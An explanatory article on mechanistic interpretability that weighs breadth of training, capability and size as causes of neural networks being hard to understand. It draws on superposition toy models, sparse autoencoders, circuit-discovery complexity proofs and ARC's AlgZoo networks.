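# What makes a neural network hard to understand: breadth of training, level of capability or number of parameters

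## What does it mean for a network to be hard to understand?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training, not from rules written by a programmer. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of machine learning, look inside such programs to try to work out what they compute. They can explain nearly everything about a network with ten adjustable numbers, but nobody can do the same for a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot. The large model learned from far more varied material than the tiny one, is far more skilled, and is far bigger. Which of these differences makes it hard to understand is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what "understand" means.

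A network consists of layers of units, which many papers call neurons. A unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activity for that input. The weights and a few added constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the outputs are. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the activity still changes with the input. Anyone who has the network can print all of these numbers, but it is hard to say what they mean.

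A simple way to start studying a network is to pick one unit and find what it responds to. In an image network, a unit may become active whenever a photograph shows a dog's snout. "Snout" is then a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. A feature can also be represented by a direction, a fixed pattern of activity across many units whose overall strength rises and falls with the property. A single unit can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a unit in the image network InceptionV1 that became active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

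For years the leading explanation of such units was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata instead blames flawed network designs and weak tools. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car unit responded to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic therefore depends partly on how hard someone has looked for what its inputs have in common.

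A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read one chosen concept, such as whether a sentence is positive, from a network's activity. Researchers can use probes to find only the concepts they think to look for, and a concept that a probe can read may still play no part in the network's output. A circuit is a set of units in the network, and the connections between them, that researchers believe performs a particular computation.

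### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features without anyone naming them in advance. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the recorded activity of the first. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, built a large one at OpenAI for GPT-4, then the company's leading language model. Let $x$ be the activity of one layer on one token (a word or piece of a word), written as a list of $d$ numbers. Their method is

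$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first formula encodes the activity by subtracting a constant list $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and multiplying the result by a matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$. This gives $n$ scores, one for each feature in the dictionary, with $n$ usually far larger than $d$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second formula decodes the remaining scores into $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activity. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the $k$ remaining features, each multiplied by its score. The third formula is the penalty, the squared distance between the approximation and the original. Training adjusts the matrices and the constant list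 to make that distance small on average.

Suppose an autoencoder has three features for two units, with feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions with no constant, and only the highest-scoring feature is kept. The activity (3.1, 3.9) gives scores of 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98, so the autoencoder keeps the third feature and describes the activity of two units as one feature spread across both. The decoder returns about (2.99, 3.98), with a squared error of about 0.02. Keeping the second feature instead would have given an error of 9.6.

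Without the limit $k$, the autoencoder could reproduce any activity by combining hundreds of directions, and no single direction would have to mean anything. Older versions instead penalize the total size of the scores, which has the side effect of shrinking them all towards zero. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activity. Nothing in the formulas rewards meaning, so somebody still has to check whether the features make sense. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce every activity perfectly with one feature at a time and reveal no structure.

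### Four kinds of difficulty

That check is one of several that researchers run, and they have not agreed on a standard. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, lists as one of the field's main problems the lack of accepted measures of whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful. Researchers use at least four different quantities.

Readability is how well a person or a scoring program can tell what a unit or feature responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured it with human participants. They showed people pictures that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps of where it fires, then asked them either to click where it should fire in a new picture or to write a short description. They dropped an older test, in which people choose which of two new pictures activates a unit, because people could beat chance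 even with nearly uninformative examples. When they reran that test with such examples, participants should have scored 50%, but scored 60.0% on the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, presumably by ruling out the wrong answer. An earlier study had rated ResNet-50 more readable, with a score of 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from each network's own baseline, ViT-B/32 scores higher, with 27 points against 23 for ResNet-50.

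Automatic scoring also has flaws. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". One well-known scoring program gives the explanation "the word stop" a high score, although it covers many phrases on which the feature doesn't fire. Results also depend on how strict the test is. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of single neurons in the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When the second model had to imitate the neuron token by token, the imitation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. A unit can respond to unrelated inputs yet have one clear effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap,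 2026) describes a neuron that promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote a Gospel.

Coverage is the share of a network's activity or behaviour that an explanation accounts for. The usual test replaces a layer's real activity with a reconstruction based on the explanation and measures how much the loss rises, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists as the "Delta LM Loss". Turning that rise into a percentage requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature autoencoder scored 98.2% against a baseline of setting the layer's activity to zero, but zeroing the layer damages the model so badly that almost any substitute scores well by comparison. By the measure they prefer, GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted predicted text only as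 well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Researchers can also fix the coverage and count how many components are needed to reach it. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the little-known group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model of Google's Gemma 3 family to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model therefore looks easier to understand when measured by share, but much harder when measured by number.

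Uniqueness means that only one explanation passes the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tried every possible circuit and measured its error, the fraction of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole network. Eighty-five circuits had an error of zero. The units of each could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another. Méloux and colleagues allow that this may not matter to someone who wants only to predict or steer the network, but it matters to someone who wants to know how the network gets its answer, because the explanations differ on what the steps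 are or where in the network they happen.

The most demanding standard is a complete explanation, derived from the weights, that predicts the network's performance without sampling its outputs. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets this standard and scores an estimate by how close it comes to the true performance for a given amount of computing. ARC has met the standard for a ten-parameter network, but not yet for a 432-parameter one that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Its researchers can interpret five of that network's 16 hidden units; one holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other eleven have dense connections that nobody has explained, and the small errors in each approximate interpretation add up. Nobody has used these interpretations to produce a good estimate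 of the 95.3%. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly for this general kind of full understanding in vastly larger models, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work with nearer-term uses in safety.

By these standards, one network can be more readable than another but less well covered, as an invented example shows. Two networks sort photographs into apples and pears. Each has 100 units in its last layer and gets 95% right, where guessing would get 50%. In the first network, 90 units have obvious meanings, such as a stalk or a patch of red, and ten make no sense to anyone. When researchers switch off those ten, accuracy drops to 55%, so the readable units account for only 5 of the 45 points by which the network beats guessing, or 11%. In the second network, only ten units are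 readable, but accuracy is still 93% with the other 90 off, so the readable units account for 43 of the 45 points, or 96%.

Suppose also that in the second network the stalk units alone give 93%, and so do the colour units alone. Then "it goes by the stalk" and "it goes by the colour" both pass the coverage test, so neither explanation is unique. Neither one lets anyone calculate from the weights that the network will be right 95% of the time, so they still have to run it on photographs to find that out.

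Real disputes can also arise from different standards of understanding. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job (a pole is a neuron's positive or negative activity), and adds that the figure depends on what counts as "one thing". Jacob Hilton of ARC, according to *Media Monitor*, wrote in response that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. Cammarata's estimate is about readability, so both can be true if Hilton was using something like ARC's own standard.

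### Breadth, capability and size

Size, the number of parameters, is the easiest of the proposed causes to measure. ARC's networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and Cammarata's essay covers models with trillions. Measuring size still involves choices, because width (units per layer) and depth (number of layers) can grow separately, and a mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

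Capability is how well a network does its task, including how far it surpasses the best people or current human knowledge. Studies measure it with tests suited to the task. Colin and colleagues used three for vision: naming what a photograph shows, marking out its regions, and identifying which patches belong to the same object. Such scores can compare networks on the same task, but they cannot be converted into a chess rating. Higher scores can also reflect different kinds of gain. A network that improves at labelling everyday photographs is getting closer to what people can already do, whereas a chess program that beats every grandmaster may be using ideas that no person has.

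Breadth is the variety of the data or tasks in a network's training, and it has no agreed unit. Méloux and colleagues count the logic gates that one small network must compute, from one to six. Colin and colleagues treat breadth as two categories, comparing ordinary image classifiers with foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very broad data for use in many tasks. Others count training examples or subject areas. These measures can't be converted into one another, and some can mislead. For example, a billion near-identical photographs would count as a lot of data despite having very little variety.

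In practice, breadth of training, capability and number of parameters rise together. A company that pays for a bigger network usually also trains it on more varied data, and the result performs better. This makes it hard to tell which factor matters. If researchers managed to explain more of a chess network than of a frontier language model, there would be three possible reasons. The chess network learned only one game, it is at least a thousand times smaller, and it plays chess far better than any person but can do nothing else. Any one of these differences could explain the gap, or two could explain it while the third had the opposite effect. Comparing more pairs of networks does not help if all three factors differ each time.

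Identifying the cause requires comparisons that change one factor and hold the other two fixed. Méloux and colleagues' experiments come close. One series widened the hidden layers from two units to five and kept the task to a single logic gate, while another kept the width at three and increased the number of gates. Every network was trained until its error per gate fell below the same threshold, so capability hardly varied. The number of competing explanations rose with width and fell as the number of gates rose from one to four. The control was imperfect, because each added gate also added an output unit and a few parameters. The factors are harder to separate in large networks. Colin and colleagues compared four foundation models with a conventional classifier of matching size, but the foundation models also did better on standard tests and had been trained by different methods. Size therefore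 can't explain any difference in readability between them, but breadth, capability or training method could.

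## Why might breadth, capability or size cause the difficulty?

Training on varied material could crowd more features into the same units. A very capable network could use concepts that people don't have. A big network has more parts to search. These mechanisms affect different kinds of understanding, and they imply different results when a researcher changes one factor and holds the others fixed.

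### Breadth: more features in the same space

The breadth explanation relies on superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks so small that they knew every feature in advance. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, each of which counts as one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into $m$ numbers and then recover it:

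$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$ in the $m$-dimensional space. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $b$ is a list of constants, and $I_i$ sets how much errors on feature $i$ count.

Elhage and colleagues gave such a network five features and two dimensions. When every feature is always present, the network represents the two most important features in a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four features in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it keeps all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

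Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so they overlap by cos 72°, about 0.31. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by about −0.81. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the network reads 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative constant can suppress the two false readings of 0.31. The constant also lowers the correct reading, so the trained network's directions are slightly longer to compensate.

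The loss explains why the network puts up with this. For inputs with exactly one feature present, at full strength, it becomes

$$L_1 = \sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2 .$$

The left-hand sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the right-hand sum is the loss from interference between the features that the network keeps. If all five features are equally important and the constants are zero, keeping two features and dropping three gives a loss of 3. Keeping two opposite pairs and dropping one feature gives a loss of 1, because the features in each pair interfere only negatively and ReLU removes negative interference. The pentagon gives a loss of about 0.95, the sum of the squares of ten overlaps of 0.309. Without ReLU, the negative overlaps would also count, and the pentagon's loss would be 7.5. A linear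 network therefore gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions.

The arrangement fails when several features are present together. If two features 144° apart both have a value of 1, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62, so the strongest reading is for a feature that isn't there. If each feature is present 5% of the time, this error is rare, because only about 2% of inputs contain two or more features. If each were present half the time, 81% of inputs would contain two or more, so superposition is useful only when features are rare.

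Elhage and colleagues measure crowding by the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. In the pentagon this is $1/(1 + 2\times0.309^2 + 2\times0.809^2)$, or two fifths. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1.

If a layer has two dimensions and the number of features rises from two to five, each feature's share of a dimension can fall from 1 to 0.4. If the layer then widens to five dimensions, the five features no longer have to share. Breadth should therefore make a network of fixed width harder to read, while extra width should make it easier to read if breadth stays the same.

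The toy models support this only within limits. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, doubling the width doubles the number of features the network learns and leaves each one as crowded as before. Extra width reduces crowding only once the width approaches the number of features worth storing, which for a language model might be far beyond any practical width. Adding features also stops affecting crowding once they greatly outnumber the dimensions, but how rare the features are still affects it. Broader data could plausibly make features rarer, since a feature for bishops would be active in most chess positions but in hardly any passages of general text. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

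Crowded directions also lead to polysemantic units. In another experiment, a network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 hidden neurons. Both numbers stayed fixed while the frequency of the features varied. When the features were always present, each neuron was used for a single feature. When each feature was present 10% of the time, a few neurons were used for more than one, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic.

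Researchers who test a network only on narrow data can miss superposition, the overlap between features that occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two bundles of ten features, where the features in a bundle always appeared together. The network gave the features within each bundle nearly perpendicular directions, but the directions for the two bundles overlapped. If large models do the same, a broadly trained model could seem free of superposition to someone who tests it only on legal documents.

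Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of this carries over to real networks. Their features are independent numbers chosen in advance, but a real network comes with no predefined list of features. If Cammarata is right that flawed designs and weak tools account for most polysemantic units, crowding explains much less than it seemed to in 2022. A rival idea, the diversity hypothesis, predicts that broader training makes features more readable.

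### What advocates of narrow AI claim

Several campaigners and researchers want companies to build specialised systems instead of general ones. They write mostly about control, testing or proof, though people often credit them with the view that narrow networks are easier to understand.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, calls AI systems "largely unexplainable" in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) and does not exempt narrow ones. In its chapter *Engineering the future*, he describes the Go program AlphaGo as "capable but narrow and very controllable". He also recommends building composite systems from parts that work together in ways people can monitor and understand, though he allows that some parts might be black boxes. A program can be controllable in this sense even if nobody can interpret its weights.

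According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants people to specify what a tool should do and an untrusted AI to write the tool, along with a proof that it meets the specification. A valid proof would establish this whether or not anyone could understand the network that produced it.

Tegmark comes closer to the breadth explanation in a technical paper, *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), which says that narrow systems may "be easier to understand mechanistically". The claim is one hedged clause in the introduction and relies on citations of earlier work. The paper's experiments test when a narrow network can be trained from scratch and how well a broad one can be cut down.

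Those experiments do show that researchers can't always test the breadth explanation by narrowing a network's training while keeping its capability fixed. In one task, a network receives 64 bits and must determine whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions is odd. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on this task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they added four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 positions, 27 of 40 networks learned it, probably by solving the easier tasks first and then combining the answers. The task is contrived, and Michaud and colleagues point out that narrow training works well in many fields.

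They also trained networks on two unrelated families of such tasks, then removed the neurons that mattered least to one family. With a little retraining, the networks could often recover some performance on the other family, so the two families had been sharing neurons. The amount of sharing varied a lot with the random starting weights. This fits the idea that separate skills get tangled in a broadly trained network, although sharing neurons is not the same as having too few dimensions.

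Other arguments for narrow systems concern behaviour. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes a well-tuned narrow system as "auditable, and certifiable", provided its inputs resemble its training data. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that people can use general systems in so many unforeseen ways that developers struggle to test them all. These are good reasons to prefer narrow systems for some jobs, but they aren't evidence that the internal workings of narrow networks are easier to understand.

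El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, favour specialisation partly because it may make systems easier to audit, but they also give a reason not to equate narrow with simple. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. By that definition, a program that only recommends content is specialised, yet they note that it may contain trillions of parameters. The range of tasks users can ask of a network is separate from both its size and the breadth of its training.

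### Capability: from confused concepts to alien ones

Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability and a coauthor of *Toy Models of Superposition*, had earlier proposed that difficulty depends on capability. In his hypothesis, the trend in how readable networks are reverses twice as they get stronger. Hubinger (2019) describes this as a curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah confirmed in the comments that the description was accurate.

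Very simple models are easy to understand. Linear regression, for instance, multiplies each input by a coefficient that anyone can look up. Olah thinks somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused approximations. Models stronger than these have crisp concepts that people recognise. Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, from 2014, is easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker image network from 2012. Olah expected this improvement to continue until about human level, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

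Only the last part of the curve is purely about capability. The early dip depends on capacity, which is largely a matter of size, so a bigger network with the same skill might also avoid it. The evidence for the rise in the middle came from a few image networks that differed in size and design as well as accuracy. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would fall on the curve, Olah gave an answer that the discussion records as "wild speculation". Olah thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack, but that people might still be able to understand them with effort.

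An abstraction is "alien" in this sense if it takes a lot of work to learn. Olah expected to see abstractions that are very useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more work to master. Studying ordinary image networks had already taught Olah a good deal about telling dog breeds apart. The difficulty therefore depends partly on what the reader already knows. If Go professionals spent a year learning a program's concept, the program would become easier to explain even though it had not changed.

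Hubinger doubts that the final fall in readability is inevitable and suggests that it occurs only because the reader is an unaided human. For a person working with AI assistants, readability might keep rising, or at least level off. But this changes the standard of understanding, because if an assistant grasps the concept and the person only trusts its report, the network is readable to the assistant rather than to the person.

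A different argument against the alien stage is that capable networks converge. Researchers have repeatedly found units with the same job in separately trained networks. Elhage and colleagues cite curve detectors, which appear reliably in good enough vision models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, is the best-known version of the idea. They argued that as networks improve, they increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, even when one is trained only on images and another only on text. Their reasons were that fewer solutions can handle many tasks at once, that bigger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and that training favours simple ones. Human concepts also come from dealing with the same world, so if all good representations of it resemble one another, a very capable network's concepts should have much in common with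 ours and remain understandable to us.

Huh and colleagues found that agreement between image and text networks was growing but had reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and they left open whether the rest was noise or real difference. Two of their three reasons for expecting networks to converge also concern breadth and size, so a superhuman network that has only ever played one game would be under less pressure to converge.

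More important, different networks can learn the same features without people understanding those features. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that humans understand, but decided against it partly because AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might discover some important chemical structure that nobody initially understands. Ten protein networks could all find that structure because it is real, and it would still be new to every biochemist. One explanation would then cover all ten networks, but their convergence would not make that explanation easy to find.

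Even familiar concepts can be hard to find. Daniel Filan pointed out in a later comment reviewing Hubinger's post that people understand their own concepts well, yet neuroscientists can't recover them in detail from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. If the same is true of artificial networks, Olah's curve describes how readable a feature is once somebody has isolated it, but not whether anyone can isolate it or whether the isolated features account for much of what the network does.

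### Size: more parts to search

The simplest argument about size is that a bigger network takes longer to read. Olah accepted this in 2019. Hubinger reports that Olah thought people could in principle translate a neural network into readable code, and that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. On this view, a network with ten times as many neurons takes about ten times as much work to understand, but its individual neurons are no harder to understand.

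Finding a circuit can become much harder as a network grows, because a circuit is a combination of neurons and a network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible subsets. For 100 neurons that is about $10^{30}$ subsets, and a computer testing a billion every second would need around 40 trillion years to test them all. Méloux and colleagues could try every circuit because their network had only six hidden units.

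Circuit discovery is the task of finding the parts of a network that produce a given behavior. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, given standard assumptions in computer science, many versions of this task have no method that is fast on every network, even among methods that avoid trying every possible circuit. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, such as its square or cube. The proofs cover multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also form part of every transformer, the design behind most language models.

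A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is switched off. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons for a given input is NP-complete. This means that a proposed circuit is easy to check, but a fast way to find one would also give fast solutions to a huge family of other problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is in a harder class, and even checking a proposed circuit is hard. A circuit that passes every test on a chosen dataset can therefore still fail on other inputs.

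Accepting a circuit that is close to the smallest does not help. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out five kinds of approximation, including methods that are right only with high probability.

Adolfi and colleagues then asked what makes the problem hard. Sometimes computing time grows explosively only with one quantity, so the problem is manageable whenever that quantity stays small. They found that the problem remains hard even for networks with only four layers, one input unit and one output unit. Limiting the weights, or the size, depth and width of the circuit itself, doesn't remove the difficulty either. The same is true, at bounded depth, of finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, a small set whose activity can be swapped in to control the output, or the neurons that every sufficient circuit must use.

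The smallest-circuit problem becomes manageable if the total number of neurons is kept small or, equivalently, if both depth and width are. The width of the whole network is not among the quantities that can be limited while the problem stays hard. Since the problem is already hard with four layers, and limiting both depth and width makes it manageable, the difficulty in a shallow network must come from its width. This is a problem for the breadth explanation's remedy of widening the network to give crowded features more room, because the extra width also enlarges the search.

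Some tasks in interpreting a network stay easy at any size. One is to find the neurons that respond above a threshold to every input in one set (pictures of dogs, say) and below it to every input in another. Another is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output for a given input and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. One method is to switch neurons off one by one until the output changes. The circuit is the set of neurons still on just before the change, and the last neuron switched off is essential to it. A network of 1,000 neurons needs at most 1,000 such steps, but the circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

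Size should therefore affect some of the four kinds of understanding more than others. There is no reason to expect size itself to make an individual unit less readable, but it should make short explanations with high coverage much harder to find. It should also make it harder to establish that an explanation is unique, since Adolfi and colleagues also proved that counting the sufficient circuits in a network is computationally hard.

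These worst-case results guarantee that any fast method will fail on some networks, but a network produced by ordinary training might have a helpful structure that the hardest cases lack. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experimental evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or include unnecessary neurons. The single-input version of the problem can also be translated into satisfiability, a logic problem for which programmers have built solvers that often work well in practice despite the same worst-case barrier. The proofs make it reasonable to expect trouble as networks grow, but they don't establish how large a real network has to be before the trouble starts.

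### What each explanation predicts

We can vary breadth alone, for example, by training networks of equal size and skill on broader or narrower data. We can vary capability alone by training equally large networks on the same data for different lengths of time, and size alone by widening a network while its task and score stay the same. The table shows what each mechanism implies for such comparisons. "No change" means the mechanism gives no reason to expect one.

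| Explanation | Only breadth rises | Only capability rises | Only size rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth: features crowd together | Units become less readable as features multiply or get rarer | No change, unless the network improves by storing more features | Units become more readable once width nears the number of useful features; little change before that |
| Capability: Olah's curve | No change | Features become more readable up to about human level, then less | Confused concepts clear up if the network was too small; no change after that |
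| Capability, if networks converge on human-like concepts | Concepts become more familiar, because fewer solutions fit many tasks | Features become more readable and stay so beyond human level | Concepts become more familiar, because bigger networks find the shared solution more easily |
| Size: more parts to search | No change | No change | Single units stay as readable; small circuits with high coverage become harder to find, and uniqueness harder to establish |

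## Are tiny networks trained on one task easy to understand?

Researchers have almost completely explained a few networks that have only a few hundred parameters and do one simple task. But complete explanations exist only for surprisingly small networks, and for many tiny networks, several conflicting explanations pass the same tests. If breadth, capability and size are what make a network hard to understand, these tiny networks should be easy, because they have little of all three.

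### Finding the second-largest number

ARC released AlgZoo in January 2026. The networks it has studied longest read a list of $n$ numbers and have to say which position holds the second-largest. For the list 4, 9, 7, the answer is the third position. These networks are recurrent, meaning that they read one number at a time and update the same $d$ hidden units after each:

$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\big), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n .$$

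The $d$ weights in $W^{hi}$ bring in the new number $x_t$, and the $d^2$ weights in $W^{hh}$ carry information over from the previous step. After the last number, the $nd$ weights in $W^{oh}$ give each position a score, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The network therefore has $d + d^2 + nd$ parameters. That is 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 for two units and two numbers, 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 for four units and three numbers, and 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 for 16 units and ten numbers.

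With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's researchers built a ten-parameter network by hand that always finds it, using only weights of +1 and −1. One unit stores the first number, $x_0$, if it is positive, and the other stores its size if it is negative. When the second number, $x_1$, arrives, the units change to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. The network then gives the first position a score of $x_1 - x_0$ and the second a score of $x_0 - x_1$, so the smaller number always gets the higher score. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the units hold 3 and 0, then 0 and 2, and the scores are −2 and 2.

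The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are less regular. Because ReLU is made of two straight lines, the input plane splits into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the second score minus the first equals $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with $a_0$ and $a_1$ both positive. In four of the wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove the network is right. The other two contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the correct answer flips, so the network is accurate there only if the coefficients are nearly equal.

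They match to about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. The small mismatch tilts the line where the network changes its answer. The tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges, or 1/2,048 in total. The test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction from the origin, so the predicted error rate is $1/(2\pi \times 2{,}048)$, about one in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this.

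ARC calls a prediction derived from the weights a "mechanistic estimate". This one took only a few calculations, whereas measuring such a rare error by sampling takes tens of thousands of runs.

A long explanation that just lists what the network does in every case could still give an accurate estimate. ARC uses surprise accounting to rule this out. Each fact that the explanation has to check in the weights adds bits to a total, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. Any accuracy that the explanation leaves unexplained adds more. ARC counts the network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select it.

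The explanation of the ten-parameter network takes 40 bits in total and leaves almost nothing unexplained. The signs of the weights take 10 bits, checking whether four of the weights are larger or smaller than 1 takes 4, finding the larger coefficient in four wedges takes 4, and the two near-matches between coefficients take 11 each. ARC says this total "plausibly matches" the amount of optimization in training, which probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. This is ARC's judgement, as it did not measure how many bits training used.

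### Where the explanation stops

Checking every wedge works only because there are six. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so a region-by-region explanation would soon take more bits than the weights themselves. For the 32-parameter network, which is 98.5% accurate, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. Their estimates did about as well as sampling with the same amount of computing, and they think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network.

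That approach also fails for the 432-parameter network, so the researchers looked for features. They found a group of units that receive few strong connections from the rest. One unit holds the largest number before the most recent one, and another holds how far the most recent number exceeds that maximum. A third combines these two values to find the largest number when one particular position is left out. Such features are useful because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out.

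The researchers then built a network by hand that computes this "leave-one-out" maximum for all ten positions and gets 99% right. However, it uses 22 hidden units, and the trained network has only 16. They could not match most of the trained units to units in their own design, so they don't know how the trained network does the task.

Readers of ARC's post have made some progress. One found that four units closely follow a weighted sum of the two largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in their activity, though it fits some cases less well. Martin Keane sorted the units into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", plus three special cases, and found that switching off almost any unit badly reduced accuracy. That makes it unlikely that a small circuit is responsible for most of the network's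 accuracy. Keane also worked out which units are on at each step, which turns the rest of the calculation into matrix multiplication. But these patterns came partly from watching the network run, and ARC's standard requires deriving them from the weights.

ARC's more modest target is a mechanistic estimate that is as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding a network can beat sampling alone. Suppose a network gives a certain output only when three independent conditions hold, and each holds for about one input in a million. Random sampling would take around $10^{18}$ samples to find that output once. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

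ARC would consider meeting even this target a major breakthrough for the 432-parameter network. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk from 31 August, Hilton (2026) still described these models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and proposed matching sampling as a practical intermediate goal.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) succeeds with much larger networks, but these have random weights and no training. Some have four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 330,000 parameters. The method estimates a network's average output by tracking an approximate distribution of activity from layer to layer, starting from a bell curve and keeping the most important deviations. In some cases it is as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. Its advantage grows as the layers get wider, but the method breaks down as networks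 get deeper.

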